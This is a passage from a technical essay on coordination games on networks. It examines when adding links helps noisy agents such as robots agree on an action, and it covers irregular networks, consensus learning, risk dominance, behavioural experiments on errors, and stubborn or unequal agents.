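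A theorem about such sums, in *A reverse Sidorenko inequality* (2018), identifies the worst arrangement. It covers every model in which neighbours tend to match, which physicists call ferromagnetic, and the robots' game is one of them. Among networks in which everyone has K links, Z per agent is largest when the agents form separate complete groups of K + 1. For the robots, this gives a guarantee for any regular network of N agents:

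success probability ≥ (success of a complete network of K + 1 agents)^(N/(K + 1))

For the ring of 14 at θ = 0.3 and β = 2, this bound guarantees 24%, and the true figure is 28%. The earlier bound, which assumes evenly split neighbours, guarantees only 0.6%.

### The price of irregularity

By 2026, Wang and colleagues had narrowed the claim. They argue that regular networks are best when β is small or the network is large, and say the general case is unresolved.

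The argument for small β starts from agents who flip coins. Write sᵢ = 1 if agent i works and sᵢ = −1 if it is idle. On a network with L links, the potential is then

Φ = L/4 + ¼ Σ sᵢsⱼ (over links) + c Σ dᵢsᵢ (over agents), with c = ¼ − θ/2

Under coin-flipping, every sᵢ and every product sᵢsⱼ averages zero, and all of them are uncorrelated with one another. The average of Φ is therefore L/4, and its variance is

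σ² = L/16 + c² Σ dᵢ²

For small β, the logarithm of Z is approximately N ln 2 + βL/4 + β²σ²/2. With the number of links fixed, only the sum of squared degrees can vary in this approximation, and it is smallest when all degrees are equal. If equal degrees are impossible, the sum is smallest when they differ by at most one.

A comparison of a regular network with an irregular one gives what Wang and colleagues call the price of irregularity:

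ln(success on the regular network / success on the irregular one) ≈ β²c²N × Var(d)/2

where Var(d) is the variance of the degrees in the irregular network. The price rises with the number of agents and with the square of β, and it vanishes at θ = 1/2, where c is zero. (The paper's definition has the two values of Z the wrong way round, but its final formula is correct.)

Four robots with four links show how far to trust the formula. They can form a ring, or a triangle with the fourth robot attached to one corner, in which case the degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1 and their variance is 0.5. With θ = 0.3:

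| β | Success on the ring | Success on the triangle with one attached robot | True ratio | Ratio from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 28.5% | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 63.5% | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 1.03 | 1.28 |

The formula predicts the direction of the effect correctly each time but estimates its size poorly. At β = 1 and β = 2 it underestimates the loss, partly because it ignores triangles. The next term of the expansion lowers the logarithm of success by β³/64 for every triangle, since three mutually linked robots can reinforce one another's mistakes. At β = 5 the formula greatly overestimates the loss, because both networks already have success rates close to 100%.

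Wang and colleagues base their result for large networks on a Gaussian approximation. They prove that, if no agent has too large a share of the links, the distribution of Φ under coin-flipping approaches a Gaussian as the network grows. They then replace the average of exp(βΦ) with its value for an exact Gaussian. This gives the same formula for Z as before, but now supposedly for every β.

That step isn't safe, because a bell curve describes typical joint choices, in which about half the agents work, while Z at a moderate β depends mostly on rare ones, in which nearly all agents agree. These lie far out in the tail, where the bell curve can be badly wrong. For a ring of 100 robots with θ = 0.3 and β = 5, the approximation gives a success probability of nearly a trillion, but the true value is 90%. The ring meets all the conditions of the theorem, so the proof doesn't establish that regular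 networks are best in large groups at every β.

For moderate β, the paper offers a lower bound on success based on λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents are linked. This number equals K on a regular network of degree K, and on an irregular network it is always larger than the average degree. The printed bound is

success probability ≥ [1 + exp(−βλ₁|1 − 2θ|/2)]^(−N)

The bound fails for a network of 20 fully linked robots plus one more robot linked to only one of them. At θ = 0.3 and β = 2, it guarantees 99% success, but the extra robot alone lowers the true rate to 80%. The last step of the proof uses an equality that holds only for regular networks. For other networks the bound needs an extra factor, which reduces the guarantee in this example to about 0.02%. With that factor, the bound is highest for regular networks, as Wang and colleagues say, but this doesn't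 prove that regular networks succeed more often.

Their numerical evidence is more encouraging. With 14 agents and 42 links, a regular network beat all the randomly generated irregular ones, and the loss rose roughly in line with N × Var(d) in networks of several sizes. But random networks with this many links rarely have a severe bottleneck, so such tests are unlikely to include a case like the two teams of nine. A designer can reasonably use even degrees as a rule of thumb, but should also check that no large group is nearly cut off from the rest.

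### Equal strengths on every link

The optimum is much easier to find if links can have fractional strengths. In their 2025 paper on link strengths, Wang and colleagues sought the design that minimizes the inverse of the success probability plus a penalty for strength, and they used convexity to show that equal strengths are optimal.

The inverse of the success probability is convex in the link strengths, which means that its value for a blend of several designs is never higher than its average across those designs. It is a sum of terms of the form exp(β[Φ(a) − Φ(a*)]), where a is any joint choice and a* is the correct one. Each Φ is a weighted sum of the link strengths. The exponential of such a sum is convex, and adding convex terms gives a convex total.

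Rearranging the agents in an optimal design does not change the value being minimized, because the agents are all alike. Averaging the link strengths over every possible rearrangement gives every pair the same strength, and by convexity the value for this averaged design is no higher than for the original.

For example, three robots with θ = 0.3 and β = 2 succeed 49.1% of the time when they are linked in a path from A to B to C, with both links at full strength. Any of the three can be in the middle, and averaging the link strengths over the three possible paths gives a triangle in which every link has a strength of two thirds. The total strength is still 2, but the success rate rises to 51.6%.

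The argument doesn't carry over to whole links. Blending three paths gives a triangle of fractional links, which a designer with two whole links couldn't build. The 2025 theorem therefore leaves the question about regular networks open.

The result also depends on allowing a link between any two agents. When five agents are in a line, the best strengths are 0.536 for the two outer links and 0.506 for the two inner ones, which partly makes up for the end agents having only one neighbour. Wang and colleagues report that equal strengths would raise the cost from 26.5 to 29.5, but this is a miscalculation. Their formula gives 26.4758 for equal strengths and 26.4753 for the best ones, so equal strengths are almost as good in this case.

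### Influence among people who average opinions

Evenness also matters when people pool estimates of a fact, for a different reason. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied DeGroot's averaging model with agents whose first estimates are independent and unbiased. If Tⱼᵢ is the weight that agent j puts on agent i, the group normally converges on

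consensus = Σ sᵢ × (agent i's first estimate), where sᵢ = Σⱼ sⱼTⱼᵢ

The influence weights sᵢ add up to 1. By the second equation, an agent is influential if influential agents listen to it. When all links are mutual and everyone weights all their neighbours equally, the solution is simply

sᵢ = dᵢ / (sum of all degrees)

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its consensus approaches the truth, and they prove that this happens if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. Otherwise one person's error never averages out. With mutual links and equal weights, the condition is that the largest degree (number of links) shrinks to zero as a share of the sum of all degrees. This is much weaker than requiring everyone to have the same number of links. In a society of 10,000 where one person has 1,000 links and everyone else has about ten, that person's influence is only about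 1%.

For a group of fixed size, the formula for sᵢ also gives the cost of uneven degrees. If each first estimate has variance v and the average degree is K, then

variance of the consensus = (v/N) × [1 + Var(d)/K²]

The variance of the degrees therefore lowers accuracy here as it does in the price of irregularity, but the number of links has no effect of its own. The five-agent networks show the difference:

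| Network of five agents | Links | All robots work together (θ = 0.3, β = 5) | Independent estimates that the consensus is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 5 | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Ring plus one link | 6 | 99.7% | 4.8 |
| Four fully linked, one attached | 7 | 97.1% | 4.5 |
| Complete | 10 | over 99.99% | 5.0 |

Adding one link to the ring helps the robots coordinate but makes their consensus slightly less accurate, because two robots now have more influence than the other three. In the complete network, all five have equal influence again, but their consensus is no more accurate than on the ring.

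A star can fail however large it grows. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, every follower listens only to a central person and to themselves, while the centre listens a little to all the followers. The centre's influence is

(weight each follower puts on the centre) / (that weight + total weight the centre puts on followers)

The centre's influence depends on how much weight its followers give it relative to how much it gives them. If each follower puts 30% of their weight on the centre and the centre puts 10% of its weight on all the followers combined, the centre's first estimate makes up 75% of the consensus, whether there are ten followers or ten million. If both weights are 1%, it makes up half.

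An agent can also dominate when few others listen to it directly. Golub and Jackson describe a line in which each agent gives most weight to its left neighbour, and the leftmost agent gives most weight to itself. If that weight is 75%, the leftmost agent has about two thirds of all the influence in a long line, although only one other agent listens to it directly. Link counts don't show this imbalance because it comes from the weights on the links.

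Slow communication causes neither failure. If everyone listens to only one person, the group agrees at once and stays wrong. If people instead give nearly all the weight to their own opinions and spread the rest evenly over everyone else's, the group approaches the truth, but very slowly. Golub and Jackson conclude that speed and accuracy are unrelated in this model, unlike in Zollman's, where sparse networks are more accurate because they are slow.

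People may also give popular neighbours extra weight. In *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023) let each agent weight a neighbour in proportion to that neighbour's degree raised to a power α. They find that in large random networks a higher α makes the consensus less accurate, and that it can either speed up or slow down agreement. In the five-agent network with seven links, the consensus is worth 4.5 independent estimates when agents weight their neighbours equally, 4.2 when they weight them in proportion to degree, and 4.7 when they weight them in inverse proportion to degree. Giving popular neighbours less weight therefore recovers some of the accuracy lost to uneven links.

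## Whether the action that links favour is the better one

Comparing networks by their success probability makes sense only if the action counted as correct is the one the group should take, which is doubtful for hard tasks. When θ is between 1/2 and 1, Wang and colleagues count holding back, the risk-dominant action, as correct, although everyone would earn more if they all worked.

For the three robots with θ = 0.7 and β = 2, adding the third link lowers the chance that all three work from 9.9% to 6.7%. Yet each robot in the triangle earns 0.6 if all three work and nothing if all three are idle. Under the theorem, this change counts as a gain in accuracy because the chance that all three are idle rises.

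Zhang and Vasconcelos call the outcome that links favour the "correct decision" and the "optimal" equilibrium, while the 2026 paper more often uses the neutral term "risk-dominant". *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies agents who switch actions at the same thresholds as the robots. It calls the outcome in which all agents choose 1 efficient on every network if the thresholds are between 0 and 1. By that definition, links favour the inefficient outcome for half of the range of θ.

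### Why mistakes favour the safer action

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance to choose between stable outcomes. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that rare mistakes lead a population to the risk-dominant outcome, and Young showed the same in a separate paper. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains this result by counting the mistakes needed to leave each outcome.

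In a group of 101 agents who all interact with one another, with θ = 0.7, if all are idle, about 70 must start working by mistake before the others want to join them. If all are working, about 30 mistakes are enough to make the rest stop. When each agent errs with a small probability ε, the first event has probability of order ε⁷⁰ and the second of order ε³⁰. As ε shrinks, the group therefore spends nearly all its time idle.

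This count leaves out any benefit that agents give one another that doesn't affect their choices. If every robot also received a bonus of 10 for each neighbour that works, whatever the robot itself does, full work would be worth far more to everyone. But the bonus would not change any robot's comparison between its two actions, the potential function or the stationary distribution.

For hard tasks, the delays on dense networks can be an advantage. The game with θ = 0.7 mirrors the game with θ = 0.3, with work and idleness swapped. So if 20 robots with β = 5 all start working, they soon become idle on a ring but keep working almost indefinitely on a complete network. A designer who can start the robots on the action with the higher payoff should therefore prefer the dense network, even though its long-run distribution puts more weight on idleness than the ring's does.

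### Caution among unreliable agents

One can defend holding back as the right target for a group whose members often fail, because its payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Suppose everyone aims to work, but each agent fails to do so with probability e, independently of the others. An agent that works then expects to earn

(1 − e) − θ

per link. This is positive only if e is below 1 − θ. When θ = 0.7, working is worthwhile if partners fail less than 30% of the time, and when θ = 0.9 they must fail less than 10% of the time.

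The defence is plausible for sparse networks. At β = 2 and θ = 0.7, a robot at the end of a path stops working in 35% of its revisions even if its only neighbour is working. But adding links removes the unreliability that justifies caution. In a complete network of 20 robots with the same β and θ, a robot whose partners are all working stops only about once in 90,000 revisions. Having every robot work would then be an excellent target, but in that network's stationary distribution, full idleness is about 10⁶⁶ times as likely as full work.

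Engineers also have an option that economists studying human populations lack, because they can choose which payoffs their robots respond to. Suppose the true θ is 0.7, but the designer programs the three robots to choose as if it were 0.3. Their β is still 2, so their choices are as noisy as before. The group's average total payoff, calculated with the true θ, changes as follows:

| | Path | Triangle |
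|---|---|---|
| Robots respond to the true θ of 0.7 | −0.14 | −0.12 |
| Robots respond as if θ were 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.14 |

The averages in the first row are negative because a robot that works by mistake usually works alone. In the second row, adding the third link nearly triples the payoff. Links therefore amplify whichever action the robots' programmed payoffs favour, and the designer still has to make sure that action is the better one.

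### Copying whoever does best

Agents who imitate successful neighbours can reach the better-paying action without such reprogramming. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) studied agents who meet at random and move towards the action that has earned more on average. They proved that as mistakes become rare, this process selects the payoff-dominant outcome in two-action coordination games.

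With 100 idle agents and θ = 0.7, two mistakes can be enough to get everyone working. If the two agents who start working happen to meet, each earns 0.3 while everyone else earns nothing, so the others copy them. Once everyone is working, at least 24 agents must stop by mistake, and each must meet an agent who is still working, before the average payoff from working falls below zero. Two mistakes can be enough only because agents are paired at random. If all 100 agents met one another in every round, the two workers would lose heavily and nobody would copy them. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, adds that the long-run outcome depends on the size of the population and on how often agents err.

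In the robots' model, a link both affects an agent's payoff and lets it see what another agent is doing. Imitation on a fixed network separates these two functions. Suppose 20 robots on a ring earn payoffs only with their two immediate neighbours, but can see the actions and payoffs of robots up to two places away. Each copies the action of whichever robot in view, including itself, has the highest payoff per link. At θ = 0.7, if three adjacent robots start working by mistake, the middle one earns 0.3 per link. The idle robots next to the group can see and copy it, so work spreads around the ring. If robots could see only their immediate neighbours, the only working robot these idle robots could see would be the one at the edge of the group, which has a negative payoff, so they would stay idle.

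The number of mistakes needed to move between the two outcomes shows how payoff links change the result:

| 20 imitating robots, θ = 0.7 | Mistakes needed to leave full idleness | Mistakes needed to leave full work |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, seeing two places each way | 3 | 7 |
| Complete network | 15 | 6 |

On the complete network, workers earn more than idle robots only if at least 15 of the 20 are working. Rare mistakes therefore favour work on the ring and idleness on the complete network.

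Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, found the same pattern in about 1.12 million simulations. They arranged 20 to 60 agents in a circle and, for each simulation, randomly chose how far along the circle agents interacted, how far they could see, how often linked agents played, and how often agents made mistakes. In their game, an agent that responded directly to payoffs instead of imitating would choose the better-paying action only if it expected more than 58% of its partners to do so.

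More interactions, whether from wider neighbourhoods or more frequent play, made full coordination on the efficient action less likely. Wider information made it more likely, as did a larger network relative to the size of the neighbourhoods. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer had proved in 2008 that for a large class of networks, imitation selects the efficient action if information reaches beyond the agents' own interaction partners. Ille (2014), in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Random Matching*, also found that imitators on a grid are highly likely to settle on the efficient action under certain conditions. Extra links therefore help imitators reach the efficient action if they carry only information, but can hinder them if they add payoffs.

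Letting agents choose their partners can also help. Weidenholzer describes models in which agents move between locations. An agent whose neighbours play the safe action leaves instead of switching to it, so everyone ends up in locations where people play the action with the higher payoff. If some agents can't move, however, they may remain stuck with the inferior action. Other models deduct an amount from an agent's payoff for each link it maintains. Small deductions lead to the risk-dominant outcome in all three models of this kind that he reviews. Large deductions lead to the payoff-dominant outcome in two of them, while in the third either outcome can persist.

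### Trying each action once

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez (2022), in *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems*, analyse a rule called best experienced payoff. Under this rule, an agent revising its action tries every action once, each time with a newly drawn partner, and adopts the one that gave the highest payoff. It breaks ties at random and, with a small probability, picks an action at random instead.

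Their example is a group of drones choosing a radio channel. Two drones on the same channel get a payoff equal to the channel's number, and drones on different channels get nothing. Suppose there are two channels and a share x of the drones use the better one. A drone that revises adopts the better channel with probability

x + x(1 − x)/2

apart from the occasional random choice. The first term is the chance that its trial of the better channel succeeds. The second covers cases in which both trials fail and the tie goes the right way. The sum is larger than x whenever the drones use both channels, so the better channel tends to gain users. In simulations with five channels and 1,000 drones, nearly all of which started on the worst channel, the group approached the best one in fewer than 50 revisions per drone.

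Links speed this process up. Izquierdo and colleagues compared rings, random networks, complete networks and networks with a few highly linked agents, and found that groups with more links per agent got close to the best channel sooner. But agents linked to only 5% of the population were about as fast as those linked to everyone.

The rule doesn't solve the robots' problem, because the theorems exclude games in which a player who fails to coordinate does worse with the best action than with the alternative. If a robot tries working with one randomly chosen partner, it gains 1 − θ when the partner works and loses θ when the partner is idle. Trying idleness always yields zero. The robot therefore adopts work with probability x, the share already working, however hard the task is. The rule favours neither action, though random choices pull the group slightly towards an even split. In two-action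 games that meet the theorems' conditions, the best action is also risk-dominant, so the rule's success there is a gain in speed and doesn't show that it can overcome risk dominance.

### Doubts about what neighbours believe

Agents may hold back even if they make no mistakes and are almost certain that a joint task is worthwhile. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, study this problem on infinitely large networks. The task is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. An agent that attempts it gains if it is worthwhile and all its neighbours attempt it too, and otherwise takes a loss. Attempting it is therefore rational only for an agent who is sure enough that both conditions hold. The required probability is

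q = loss / (gain + loss)

Each agent receives a private signal about whether the task is worthwhile, which is correct with probability p, and sees the signals of everyone within r steps. As r grows, every agent becomes practically certain of the answer. But on an infinite line, if q is above p, nobody attempts the task in equilibrium, however large r is.

A small case shows why. Let p be 80% and q be 90%, and let agents on a line see their own signal and those of their two neighbours:

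- An agent that sees three bad signals holds back.
- An agent that sees good, bad, bad, from left to right, doesn't know the next signal on the right. There is at least a 20% chance that it is bad, in which case the right-hand neighbour sees three bad signals and holds back. The agent is therefore at most 80% sure of that neighbour and holds back too.
- An agent that sees good, good, bad holds back because its right-hand neighbour may see good, bad, bad.
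- An agent that sees three good signals is 98% sure that the task is worthwhile, but its right-hand neighbour may see good, good, bad. It therefore holds back as well.

The reasoning is longer but still holds if agents can see 100 steps in each direction. An agent with 201 good signals and no bad ones still holds back, because the neighbour on each side always sees one signal that the agent can't, and a single signal is never predictable enough. Rospuskova and colleagues compare this with a classic puzzle in which two people exchange messages to coordinate but can never be sure that the last message arrived.

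On a two-dimensional grid, an agent with the same range sees 20,201 signals, and each neighbour sees 201 that the agent doesn't. If the task is worthwhile, almost certainly about 80% of those 201 are good, and the chance that fewer than 70% are good is below one in a thousand. The agent can therefore predict what its neighbour has learned overall without knowing any of those signals individually.

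A simple rule such as "attempt the task if three quarters of the signals are good" still wouldn't work, because an agent just above the cut-off may see that its good signals lie mostly on the side that its neighbour can't see. Rospuskova and colleagues construct a stricter rule, which requires enough good signals in every sizeable region where agents' views overlap. If an agent's own view passes this test, its neighbour's view can fail only if the signals the agent can't see are unusually bad, which becomes exponentially less likely as r grows. For any q below 1, agents who see far enough can then coordinate with high probability. This proves that an efficient equilibrium exists on the grid, but not that a group will reach it, because universal caution is also an equilibrium there.

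The number of links doesn't explain the difference between the grid, where each agent has four, and the line, where each has two. If agents on the line were also linked to their second-nearest neighbours, they would have four links too. Moving one place along the line would still reveal only one new signal, so the impossibility result would apply under the same condition, q above p. A long enough line attached to a grid would also stop everyone on the grid from attempting the task. The agents on the line would always hold back, their neighbours on the grid would know this and hold back too, and so on across the grid. This depends on the assumption that a single idle neighbour ruins the attempt, which is much harsher than the robots' payoffs.

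The grid's advantage also depends on one action being risky and the other safe. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Hutchcroft studied agents who choose between equally good actions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and must agree on one by communicating locally. These agents can coordinate on the line, and can do so more efficiently than on the grid.

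## What the result assumes about payoffs and mistakes

The theorem that every added link helps holds for any connected network, but its other assumptions are restrictive. It assumes that payoffs add up over links and that agents err less when more is at stake. It also assumes that all agents have the same β and face the same θ, that links work in both directions, and that only one agent revises at a time. Relaxing some of these assumptions only weakens the effect of links, but relaxing others can reverse it.

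### Payoffs that add up

When a robot's payoff is the sum over its neighbours, a robot whose d neighbours are all working loses (1 − θ)d by staying idle, so extra links act like a higher β. If the payoff were instead the average over its neighbours, the robot would lose 1 − θ however many neighbours it had. Summing fits a task in which every partner brings a separate benefit, while averaging fits an agent that meets one randomly chosen neighbour at a time or divides a fixed amount of effort among its neighbours.

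The difference is large for 20 robots with θ = 0.3. On a ring, averaging halves every payoff, so averaged payoffs with β = 5 give exactly the same behaviour as added payoffs with β = 2.5. The two cases separate as links increase:

| Links per robot | Success if payoffs add up (β = 2.5) | Success if payoffs are averaged (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 42% | 42% |
| 4 (ring with second neighbours) | 98% | 49% |
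| 19 (complete) | over 99.99% | 52% |

With averaged payoffs, a robot whose neighbours are all working still stays idle in 2.9% of its revisions, on every network. It is never more reliable than that, so

success probability ≤ [1 + exp(−β(1 − θ))]^(−N)

which is 55% here. Links still help a little, because one neighbour's error makes up a smaller share of what a robot sees, but they cannot lift the group past this ceiling.

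Averaging payoffs also removes the long delays on dense networks. If all 20 robots start idle on the complete network, it takes about 150 revisions on average before they are all working at the same time. With summed payoffs and β = 2.5, it takes about 10¹⁷ revisions.

### Mistakes that shrink with the stakes

Ellison's agents err at a fixed rate ε, so they choose correctly in at most a fraction 1 − ε of their revisions, and the success probability cannot exceed (1 − ε)^N on any network. For agents who err 5% of the time, the maximum is 36% with 20 agents and 0.6% with 100. At θ = 0.3, a ring of 20 such agents succeeds about 35% of the time, so adding the 170 links that would complete the network can raise this by only about one percentage point.

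Adding links can also make these agents much less accurate. On a ring, four robots with θ = 0.45 and ε = 5% all work together 80% of the time, and each prefers to work if at least one of its two neighbours is working. On the complete network, this falls to 41%. Each robot now needs two of its three neighbours to be working. It would also need two if θ were 0.55, so the robots behave identically whether working or holding back is the correct action. They therefore spend as much time all idle as all working.

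Under logit choice with β = 2, the same two links raise success from 39% to 63%. A logit agent responds to the size of a payoff difference as well as its sign, so the small advantage of working at θ = 0.45 still influences its choices. The link-addition theorem depends on this sensitivity to size, and experiments are needed to test whether people have it.

### Which mistakes people make

The evidence from networks mostly supports the idea that people make fewer errors when errors cost them more. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, found that 96% of decisions in a laboratory experiment were best responses to what neighbours had just done, and that people deviated less often when it cost them more. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, arranged people in circular networks of 20, each with four neighbours, and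 paid them one unit for every neighbour who chose the same colour. The logit rule fitted their choices well, with an estimated β of 1.5. At that value, the rule predicts that people choose the worse option 18% of the time when it pays one unit less, and about 1% of the time when it pays three units less.

This corresponds to a β of about 3 in the robots' units, because a neighbour who switches colour changes the payoff difference by two units instead of one. People in such experiments are therefore in the range where links matter a great deal in the model.

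Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found instead that how often students deviated from their best response depended on the payoff from the best response, not the payoff from the deviation. They had 240 students play in groups of 20 for 200 rounds, with each student's payoff averaged over the whole group. Each group contained two factions that preferred different actions. More than 92% of choices were best responses.

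If errors become rarer as the payoff from the best response grows, adding links would make robots in a working group err less often, because each link raises their payoff. Robots in an idle group get a payoff of zero however many links they have, so they would keep trying the joint task at the same rate. Dense networks would then help keep a fully working group at work without also keeping an idle group idle.

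Many of the students' deviations were also deliberate, whereas random errors serve no purpose and don't depend on earlier errors. In rounds when one action was the best response for everybody, the faction that disliked it deviated 18% to 35% of the time, depending on the game, and the other faction 1% to 7%. A student who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% after a best response. In exit surveys, some students said they deviated to show they were unhappy with the current outcome.

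The type of error can determine which action a group ends up choosing. In one of Lim and Neary's games, 15 students preferred one action and five had a stronger preference for the other. According to the theory, rare errors at a fixed rate lead the group to the majority's action in the long run, while logit errors lead it to the minority's.

Even if people follow something like the logit rule, their β may not stay the same when links are added. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2021) had randomly matched pairs decide 300 times whether to invest in a joint project, with a payoff that changed from round to round. Half the participants saw payoffs from a narrow range and half from a wide one. At the same payoff, those used to the wide range chose more erratically. In the usual logit models, people know exactly what each action is worth and make mistakes only when choosing,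 so these models do not predict this difference.

In a second experiment, participants played against a computer whose strategy they knew, so they had no reason to be unsure how it would play. They still made the same kind of errors. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to such imprecise valuation.

This matters for the theorem because links widen the range of payoffs. With d neighbours, the payoff from working ranges from −θd to (1 − θ)d, a span of d. If people's precision β were inversely proportional to that span, adding payoffs across neighbours would have the same weak effects as averaging them. Frydman and Nunnari did not vary the number of partners, so this remains a conjecture.

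Small departures from the logit rule are less of a concern. Maddux and colleagues proved that their guarantee that agents reach a joint choice with nearly the highest potential still holds under slight changes to the rule and noise in the payoffs that agents observe. The proof does not cover an error rate that ignores the stakes altogether, because that is a larger change to the rule.

### Neighbours who are less reliable

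Mäs and Nax also found that some people deviate more than others, but in the theorem every agent has the same β. Suppose a robot with θ = 0.3 and β = 5 has two neighbours that always work. It wrongly stays idle 0.09% of the time. Linking it to a third neighbour that decides by coin flip raises this to 0.20%, because the error rate falls to 0.003% when that neighbour works but rises to 0.41% when it is idle.

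The new link helps this robot only if its third neighbour works more than 78% of the time. For a less reliable robot, with β = 1, even a link to the coin-flipper lowers the error rate, from 20% to 18%, because a neighbour who works half the time still makes working worthwhile on average when θ is below 1/2.

Unequal reliability can also stop a population from settling on one action. According to *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), a lasting mixture of both actions requires implausibly high noise if all agents are equally noisy, but only moderate noise if their noise levels differ. Wang and colleagues leave unequal reliability to future work. They ask whether a designer should link the more reliable agents to one another or to the less reliable ones, and whether the more reliable agents should revise more often.

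A stubborn agent, which never changes its action, is easier to analyse than a coin-flipper because the formula for the stationary distribution still holds for the other agents when the stubborn agent's action is kept fixed. When θ is below 1/2, every link between two responsive agents raises the chance that all responsive agents work, by the same proof as before, but every link to a stubbornly idle agent lowers that chance.

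One stubborn agent does little harm in a dense network. With 20 robots on a ring, θ = 0.3 and β = 5, the whole group works 98% of the time. If one robot is always idle, the other 19 all work only 73% of the time, because the two robots beside it each have only one working neighbour. On the complete network, the other 19 still all work over 99.99% of the time, because each has 18 other neighbours to match.

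That protection ends abruptly. On a complete network with s stubbornly idle agents and n responsive ones, the responsive agents favour full work in the long run only if

(1 − 2θ)(n − 1)/2 > θs

In a group of 20 with θ = 0.3, this holds with seven stubborn robots but fails with eight, when the other 12 are almost always idle. If the eight stand side by side on a ring, the other 12 are still all working 74% of the time, because only two of them have a stubborn neighbor.

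An adversary would spread the stubborn robots around the ring rather than place them side by side. Seven of them, with at most two responsive robots in each gap, are enough to make idleness the favoured outcome everywhere. The ring contains a local failure better than the complete network does, but it is no safer against someone who can choose which robots to corrupt. Wang and colleagues cite studies of the coordination game with cyberattacks and outside biases, but the link-addition theorem assumes that every agent responds to its neighbours.

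### Links that work in both directions

Robots with equal β can also have a neighbour that chooses at random, if links work in only one direction. Suppose a newcomer has no links and so chooses at random. If the robot with two working neighbours starts to watch the newcomer but the newcomer does not watch it, the newcomer keeps choosing at random and the robot's error rate more than doubles, as above. If the link works both ways, the newcomer has a working neighbour to match and works 97% of the time. The robot's error rate then falls to about 0.015%, a sixth of what it was before the link, partly because the link makes the newcomer more likely to work.

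The theorem also relies on mathematics that doesn't hold for one-way links. In their 2025 paper on link strengths, Wang and colleagues proved that the network game has an exact potential function only if every link has the same weight in both directions. A change in agent i's action must affect agent j's incentives exactly as much as a change in j's action affects i's.

Reliability enters the same condition, because an agent's choices depend on its β multiplied by its payoffs. If agent i puts weight wᵢⱼ on its link to j, the exponential formula for the stationary distribution requires

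βᵢwᵢⱼ = βⱼwⱼᵢ

for every link. One-way links violate this, and so do links between agents of unequal reliability. Averaged payoffs violate it on irregular networks, where an agent with two neighbours gives each a weight of 1/2 and an agent with ten gives each 1/10. In all these cases the agents still have long-run shares of time in each joint choice, but the potential no longer gives them, and the proof that links help doesn't apply.

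A small asymmetry can have large effects in other games. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, studied agents who cannot observe some of the others' actions and must estimate their own payoffs without that information. They proved that in some potential games, highly reliable agents using log-linear learning can settle on arbitrarily bad outcomes when just one agent cannot observe one other, even though the other's action barely affects the first agent's payoff. This can happen whichever reasonable estimate the first agent uses.

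Brown and colleagues showed that good outcomes remain stable if all agents have the same payoff function and all lose sight of the same unimportant agent. It can do more damage if only some agents lose sight of it, because the others may still respond to an action that those agents cannot see.

### Agents who want different things

Now let each agent i have its own task difficulty θᵢ. The potential function survives, because an agent's private cost does not depend on what others do. What changes is the effect of a new link between i and j. It multiplies the ratio of the probability of full work to that of full idleness by

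exp(β(1 − θᵢ − θⱼ))

The link therefore favours full work if the two agents' difficulties add up to less than 1, and full idleness if they add up to more. For agents with difficulties of 0.2 and 0.9 and β = 5, a link cuts the ratio by about 40%, even if the task is easy for everyone else. Different links can push the group in opposite directions when θ varies between agents, but not when all agents have the same θ.

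When preferences differ widely, unanimity is no longer a sensible standard of success. In *Random Utility Coordination Games on Networks*, Pęski (2024) studies large networks in which each agent has its own threshold, the share of neighbours who must take an action before the agent will. In his numerical example, 30% of agents always take the action, 30% never do, and the remaining 40% join if enough of their neighbours have. The possible stable outcomes are then 30% and 70% participation.

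Pęski generalises risk dominance to choose between such outcomes. In this example, the comparison comes down to the area between two lines. If the middle group's threshold is t, moving from 30% to 70% participation changes his measure by

∫ (y − t) dy, from y = 0.3 to y = 0.7, which equals 0.4 × (0.5 − t)

High participation is favoured if t is below one half. The measure rises by 0.04 when t is 0.4 and falls by 0.02 when t is 0.55.

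Whether a network reaches the favoured outcome depends on how its links are arranged. Pęski simulated about 60,000 agents with about 120 neighbours each. When neighbours were random, both 30% and 70% participation were stable for either threshold. When agents lived on a grid and interacted with everyone in the surrounding square, nearly all stable outcomes were close to the favoured one. Both networks had the same number of links, but neighbours on the grid have many neighbours in common, so a change that starts in one district can spread to the next. Pęski also proves that every sufficiently large network has an equilibrium close to the favoured outcome, provided that no single neighbour strongly influences any agent.

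Mäs and Helbing tested how strong a private preference must be to prevent agreement. In each circle of 20 people, half earned a bonus for choosing red and half for choosing blue, and most began with the colour that earned them the bonus. With a bonus of one unit, a person who never made mistakes would switch once three of their four neighbours had chosen the other colour. Two well-placed mistakes could then start a cascade around the whole circle. All three groups in this condition soon agreed on one colour and kept it until the experiment ended after 150 rounds. With a bonus of three units, switching was worthwhile only if all four neighbours had chosen the other colour, and all three groups stayed divided throughout.

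If payoffs add up, more links would weaken the bonus. With d neighbours and a bonus of P, it pays to give up one's own colour once the share of neighbours with the other colour exceeds

1/2 + P/(2d)

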